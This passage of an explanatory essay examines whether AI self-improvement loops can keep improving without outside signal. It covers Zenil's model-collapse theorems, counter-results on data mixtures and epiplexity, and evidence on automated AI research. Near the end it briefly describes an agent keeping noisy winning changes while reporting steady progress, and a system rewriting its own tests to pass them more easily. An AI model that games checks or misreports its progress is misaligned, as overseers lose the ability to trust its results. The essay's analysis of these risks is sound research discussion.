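A computer tested AlphaEvolve's discoveries, and those tests were an outside signal, so the discoveries don't show that a loop can keep improving without one. Some sceptics believe that no loop can. The most explicit attempt to prove this is Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*.

### Zenil's argument

Zenil describes the training data in each round as a mixture. Let P be the true distribution, such as that of human text, and Q_t the model after t rounds. The next model learns from

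P'_t = α_t × P + (1 − α_t) × Q_t,

where α_t is the outside share, the proportion of the data that comes from the true distribution. With α_t at 1, this is ordinary training on real data. With α_t at 0, it is a replace loop. Zenil then makes four claims:

1. If the outside share is zero, the model's entropy falls on average in every round, until few outcomes are left.
2. Such a model cannot gain information about P. It can only keep what it has or lose some.
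3. If the outside share starts above zero but shrinks towards it, random errors carry the model's average further and further from the true one.
4. A system heading for an intelligence explosion needs less and less help from people or its environment, so its outside share shrinks towards zero.

If all four are right, a fully autonomous system degenerates. Zenil adds that pooling the output of several models only delays this, because the models as a group are still training on their own output.

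He also describes cases the theorems do not cover. If the outside share never falls below some fixed minimum, and the models can represent any mixture, the loop converges to P. With unlimited data, a share of 10 percent removes a tenth of the remaining difference each round, so about 1 percent of the original difference is left after 44 rounds. The theorems also do not cover systems with fixed rules and a verifier that the model cannot alter, such as AlphaZero.

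Zenil argues that this last exemption is narrow because perfect verifiers exist only in formal settings such as games and program tests. Elsewhere, he argues, a learned verifier would decay like the model it judges, and a model would learn to exploit a simple fixed test. He concludes that the impossibility results hold wherever the truth is not written into an executable environment, but none of the theorems covers this broader claim. A thermometer is not a formal environment, but its readings don't depend on the model, so they count as outside signal under Zenil's definition. Verifiers don't have to be perfect either. In the experiment by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, a code model still improved when only a quarter of its own solutions were correct.

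A more basic problem for sceptics who use these theorems against superhuman AI is that the theorems can show that a model has stopped resembling its source, but not that it has become less able. The best result the mixture allows is a model identical to P, so even a loop with plenty of real data could do no better than imitate human text perfectly. Zenil calls the final model degenerate if it differs from P and is less varied. If P is the distribution of moves that people play in chess, a program that beats every human counts as degenerate, because it plays different moves and avoids most of the ones that people try.

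### Does falling entropy mean falling ability?

The entropy theorem relies on the same effect that removed "axolotl" from the four-word language. A finite sample tends to miss rare outcomes, so its frequencies are on average slightly less varied than those of the model that produced it. In the four-word language, with 100 words per generation, the first round removes about 0.02 of the original 1.54 bits of entropy. The theorem is sound for a model that copies the frequencies in its sample.

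Zenil's proof applies only to models that fit their samples this closely, and many training methods don't produce such models. Kernel density estimation, for example, spreads the distribution out, and if the kernels are wide enough, entropy rises every round. The model still moves away from the true distribution, but in the opposite direction to what the theorem predicts.

Lower entropy can also accompany greater ability. A model that guesses at random among ten answers has an entropy of 3.3 bits, and one that always gives the right answer has an entropy of zero. In sharpening experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues, models became more accurate after training on their own most probable answers, which nobody had checked. This result is a modest counterexample to Zenil's conclusion that a closed loop allows no growth in intelligence. The experiments used a single round of training and drew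 out ability the models already had, so they are not evidence of unlimited growth.

Experiments on language also show that copying can create structure as well as lose information. Kirby and colleagues taught people an invented language for describing moving shapes, and each learner's answers became the next learner's lessons. The words began as random strings. Within a few generations the language became regular, with one word, "tuge", for everything that moved horizontally, but it could no longer express differences in shape or colour. When the experimenters removed all but one of the scenes that shared a word between generations, the language developed reusable parts, such as a prefix for blue.

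*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar process in simple neural networks that stop training before they have fully learned their predecessor's output. In a network with a single layer, every pattern fades. If each generation recovers 90 percent of a pattern's strength, about 35 percent is left after ten generations. Networks with more layers can keep the patterns that are easy to learn while losing the irregular ones, so the language that survives is simpler and more systematic. This helps when the regularities matter more than the exceptions. The human experiments also suggest that copying alone makes a language too simple, since the useful structure appeared only after the experimenters intervened.

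### When the outside share shrinks towards zero

We can test the drift theorem on the earlier loop that estimated an average. In each round, real data multiply the old error by 1 − α, and sampling adds new error with variance v. If the share of outside data stays fixed, the error levels off. The table shows what happens when that share shrinks.

| Outside share in round t | Share in round 10,000 | Variance of the error after 10,000 rounds |
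|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 10% | 5.3v |
| Fixed at 1% | 1% | 50v |
| 1/√t | 1% | about 50v, still rising |
| 1/t | 0.01% | about 3,300v, still rising |
| Zero | 0 | 10,000v, still rising |

If the noise stays the same size, Zenil is right that a vanishing share lets the error grow without limit. He describes the growth as proportional to the number of rounds, but that is true only if the share falls at least about as fast as 1/t. With a share of 1/√t, the variance doubles only when the number of rounds quadruples.

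In an accumulate loop, the real share of the training data also falls as 1/t, yet the error stays bounded because the growing pool dilutes each round's noise. Nothing pulls the estimate back towards the truth after the first round, but its steps shrink so quickly that the total variance never exceeds 1.645v. A vanishing share of outside data therefore doesn't imply collapse by itself, and Zenil's conclusion also requires that the noise doesn't shrink in this way.

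Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly how fast real data can vanish without causing collapse. Their loop resembles training on the web. In each round, the developers add a batch of real and synthetic samples that they can't tell apart, then refit a bell curve, in any number of dimensions, to the pool of all data collected so far. The result depends on the real share of each new batch multiplied by the fraction of the pool that the batch makes up. The model converges to the true distribution if and only if these products add up to infinity over endless rounds.

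With batches of constant size, the fraction of the pool is roughly 1/t, which gives the following results.

| Real share of the new data in round t | Share in round 1,000,000 | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 10% | Falls to zero |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 7% | Falls to zero |
| 1/√t | 0.1% | Levels off above zero |
| Zero | 0 | Levels off above zero |

The expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its value after the first fit, however much synthetic data the loop adds. In an example that started with 20 real points and added 10 synthetic ones per round, the error rose by 74 percent and then leveled off.

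This is strong evidence against the drift theorem as a general law, but it gives little reason to expect much progress. A share of real data that shrinks slowly enough for convergence is still 7 percent after a million rounds. Convergence can also be extremely slow. If real data make up 10 percent of each new batch, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. At 1 percent, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. The error falls at the same rate as it would with real data alone only when real samples outnumber synthetic ones.

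Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When each batch included some new real images, the model stayed better than its first version in every round. Without new real images, the model never improved on its first version, but its error stayed bounded. When a large share of the batch was synthetic, improvement stopped after a while, which their theory doesn't predict. They suspect that their simple model and training method caused this.

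Their proof covers only bell curves. The earlier guarantee by Barzilai and Shamir covers many more kinds of model, but Turgeman and Tirer point out that it stops holding after a finite number of rounds if every batch is the same size. Nobody has proved either kind of guarantee for large language models.

### What processing cannot add

Zenil's claim about information uses a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a successor learns about the source P only through the output of the model before it, then

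information about P in Q_(t+1) ≤ information about P in Q_t.

Suppose a planet's mass could be any of eight equally likely values, and a model's training data rule out four of them. The model has 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the mass. A successor that trains only on this model's output will still lack at least 2 bits on average, however long it trains and however much text the first model writes, because the missing bits can only come from observing the planet.

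The inequality is decisive for facts of this kind. A sealed system can't learn who won an election held after its data ended, or how a new material behaves under pressure, unless its data already determine the answer. But the inequality only sets an upper limit on the information and doesn't imply that it will decline. The information can stay the same from round to round, and it will if the developers keep the original data or the first model.

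The inequality also stops applying once the next model learns from anything besides its predecessor's output. If developers use a new measurement of the planet to choose which outputs enter the training data, that choice adds information about the planet. A proof checker adds no information about planets, but it separates valid derivations from invalid ones, and the inequality doesn't measure validity.

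Now suppose the model's data don't include the planet's mass directly but do include the size and period of a moon's orbit around it. The mass then follows from Newton's laws. In information theory, the calculation adds no information because the data already determined the mass. But a model that has done the calculation can answer a question that an otherwise identical model can't.

### Information that takes work to use

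Ordinary information theory ignores this difference because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures information for an observer with limited computing time. Its clearest theorem concerns pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a random seed into a much longer string that no fast test can tell from coin flips. If a generator turns 256 random bits into a million, the string contains at most 256 bits of information for an unlimited observer, who could try every seed, but almost a million for an observer with limited time. By the limited observer's measure, a fixed program with no new input has therefore created information.

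The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The theorem alone also doesn't justify optimism about closed loops, because a model learns nothing from a million random-looking bits. Finzi and colleagues therefore separate unpredictable content from structure that a learner can extract, and they call the amount of extractable structure epiplexity. It is roughly the size of the model that a learner with a given amount of computing power would build to describe the data as briefly as possible. The training curve gives a quick estimate. The more the prediction error falls, and the longer it keeps falling, the more structure the model has absorbed.

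The researchers measured this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells with random starting states, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

- Under rule 15, the pattern was so regular that the models learned it almost at once.
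- Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looked random to them.
- Under rule 54, the error kept falling as the models used more computing power, so there was a lot to learn.

The three programs are almost the same length, and none contains any data about the world. Computation can evidently produce learnable structure, but it can also produce noise or trivial patterns, and we can't tell which from the program's length. Finzi and colleagues suggest that generated data are more likely to be informative if no quick calculation can recover the input from the output.

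AlphaZero is Finzi and colleagues' main example of a useful result. The rules of chess and the learning method fit into a short program, so by the standard measures the finished player contains hardly any more information than that program. But training took thousands of hours on Google's AI chips and produced a superhuman player whose network fills megabytes. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether the structure helps with any particular task. A system could therefore generate data rich in structure without learning anything useful from it.

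Zenil accepts much of this in a revised version of his paper. One experiment there tested how well several methods could predict the next 64 symbols of a sequence from the first 16. A small transformer trained on those 16 symbols got 54 percent right, barely better than guessing. A search through simple programs that fitted the same symbols got 75 percent right. The search had an advantage because its candidate programs included the right one. Even so, more computation gave better predictions from the same observations.

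Mathematics is the clearest case in which computation is enough for improvement. The axioms already imply every theorem provable from them, so a proof adds no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, but finding one can take centuries. A computer in a sealed room could search for proofs, check them and train a model on the valid ones for as long as it had power. The checker's results would be a signal from outside the model, because they don't depend on it, but the computer would need no contact with the world. The same is true of games and of programs with a complete specification. It is also true of physical questions that can be simulated, to the extent that the simulator's equations are right.

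### A threshold instead of a barrier

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) offers a rival theory. It accepts that many self-improvement loops stall, but attributes this to something the systems lack. The paper starts from a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann considered in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms have produced ever more complex descendants. Von Neumann inferred a critical level of complexity, below which each machine builds a simpler one and above which machines can build others more complex than themselves, in a process that "can become explosive". He thought that a machine above the threshold needed a description of itself as well as working parts.

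Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation and use the results to choose changes to itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can have access to its own complete source code, so such systems are logically possible. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it would be an improvement. This doesn't rule out self-improvement, because a system can accept only the changes it can prove or test to be better, even if it misses other improvements.

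The threshold is a hypothesis drawn from an analogy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a language model's complexity, and they present self-simulation as a possible requirement for complete autonomy, not for improvement with outside help. Human researchers have improved language models for years without fully understanding how they work. An AI system that does research could presumably do the same, so it isn't clear that an intelligence explosion would require this kind of self-knowledge.

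### Autonomy without isolation

Zenil's last claim is that a system that needs no help must get almost none of its training data from outside. This claim connects the mathematics to Good's prediction, and it is the weakest of the four.

Part of the confusion is that "closed" has two meanings. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when it generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. A loop that trains on proofs accepted by Lean can be closed in that sense and still receive outside signal in every round. Zenil's theorems assume a loop with hardly any outside signal, and removing people from a loop doesn't by itself remove that signal. In the revised paper, he says that a highly autonomous system could still continually seek outside evidence, and that a more capable system might design better experiments and instruments for gathering it.

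The revised paper also includes a small test of what outside evidence contributes. A program had to work out the hidden rule behind a sequence from its first eight symbols, then received one more symbol in each of 14 rounds. The test covered 48 such rules and scored the program's predictions on 64 further symbols.

| Source of each new symbol | Final accuracy | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
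| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true sequence, at the position the program was least sure of | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the program's hypothesis fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so internal consistency could not be used to tell which version was learning. The first version stayed where it started without decaying, as the data-processing inequality allows. The program learned fastest in the third version, where it chose its own questions, so it used the outside signal better when it had more autonomy.

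It is also unclear how to calculate an outside share for a loop that doesn't imitate. In Zenil's formula, the share is a proportion of training samples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes every sample and a test supplies the score. The outside share of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run was close to zero if measured by text, but 100 percent if measured by the number of attempts that received an outside score. The model improved greatly, so the share measured by text predicts the result poorly.

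The outside signal is even clearer when AI systems do AI research. Suppose an agent proposes a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training. It writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares their test loss on real text. The code may fail with an error, the run may use too much memory, or the loss may go up. The agent doesn't decide any of these results, even if the loop runs for months without a person looking at it.

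Outside signal of this kind can become misleading when an agent uses it to choose among many changes. If an agent tests 1,000 changes that make no difference, and each measurement has a typical random error of half a percentage point, the best of them will appear to raise the score by about 1.6 points. An agent that keeps whatever scores highest will collect useless changes and report steady progress. Testing the winners again on fresh data exposes the mistake, but someone or something has to recognize that fresh data is needed and supply it. Zenil's revised paper raises the related concern that a system that also rewrites its own tests may make them easier to pass. The risk of bad measurement is a serious objection to unsupervised self-improvement, but it doesn't depend on any theorem about entropy or drift.

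### How well AI systems do research

If outside signal is available, whether AI systems can use it to make progress is an empirical question. The work that requires the least judgement is already largely automated. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, while people still chose which problems mattered. They treat the essay as a description of the situation, not as evidence, and note that outsiders see only what the leading companies decide to publish.

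Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the published systems they surveyed improve against a fixed measure of success, and that people audit the results. They distinguish this from open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes how it judges improvement. Good's argument doesn't clearly depend on the open-ended kind. Designing better machines against fixed tests of ability might be enough for a long time, provided the tests measure what matters.

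The strongest evidence for automated research comes from problems with such tests, as in AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's computing infrastructure. Other systems change their own software, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites the code around its language model. Zhang and colleagues point out that even this system depends on benchmarks and criteria that people designed. They class nearly all current systems as weak self-improvers, which get better at their tasks while their method of improving stays the same, so the gains diminish. In their view, no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

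Automated systems do less well at open-ended research. Chen and colleagues report that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. They also cite evidence of "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but it accumulates no knowledge of method. Salvaggio gives a similar example of agents that did not abandon failed approaches.

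Agents with these weaknesses can still be useful in a self-improvement loop. An agent with poor judgement can find improvements if it runs thousands of small experiments and a reliable test picks out the successes. Judgement matters more when each experiment takes a lot of compute, as a full-size training run does, because a developer can run only a few and has to choose them well.

AI research includes both checkable tasks and open-ended ones. A computer can check whether a change to the training code lowers the test loss, but not whether test loss is still the right thing to measure. Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction in a similar way. Part of it is a verification problem, which better tests could ease, and part is deciding what deserves testing. Even that decision eventually gets outside feedback, since some lines of research lead to better models and others don't.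 But the feedback may take months or years to arrive, and it is a single result for a whole programme of work, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics problems gets millions of results in one training run. An AI system that had to learn research judgement from the success of its own projects would get very few results, unless it could run many projects at once or learn from the record of past human research.
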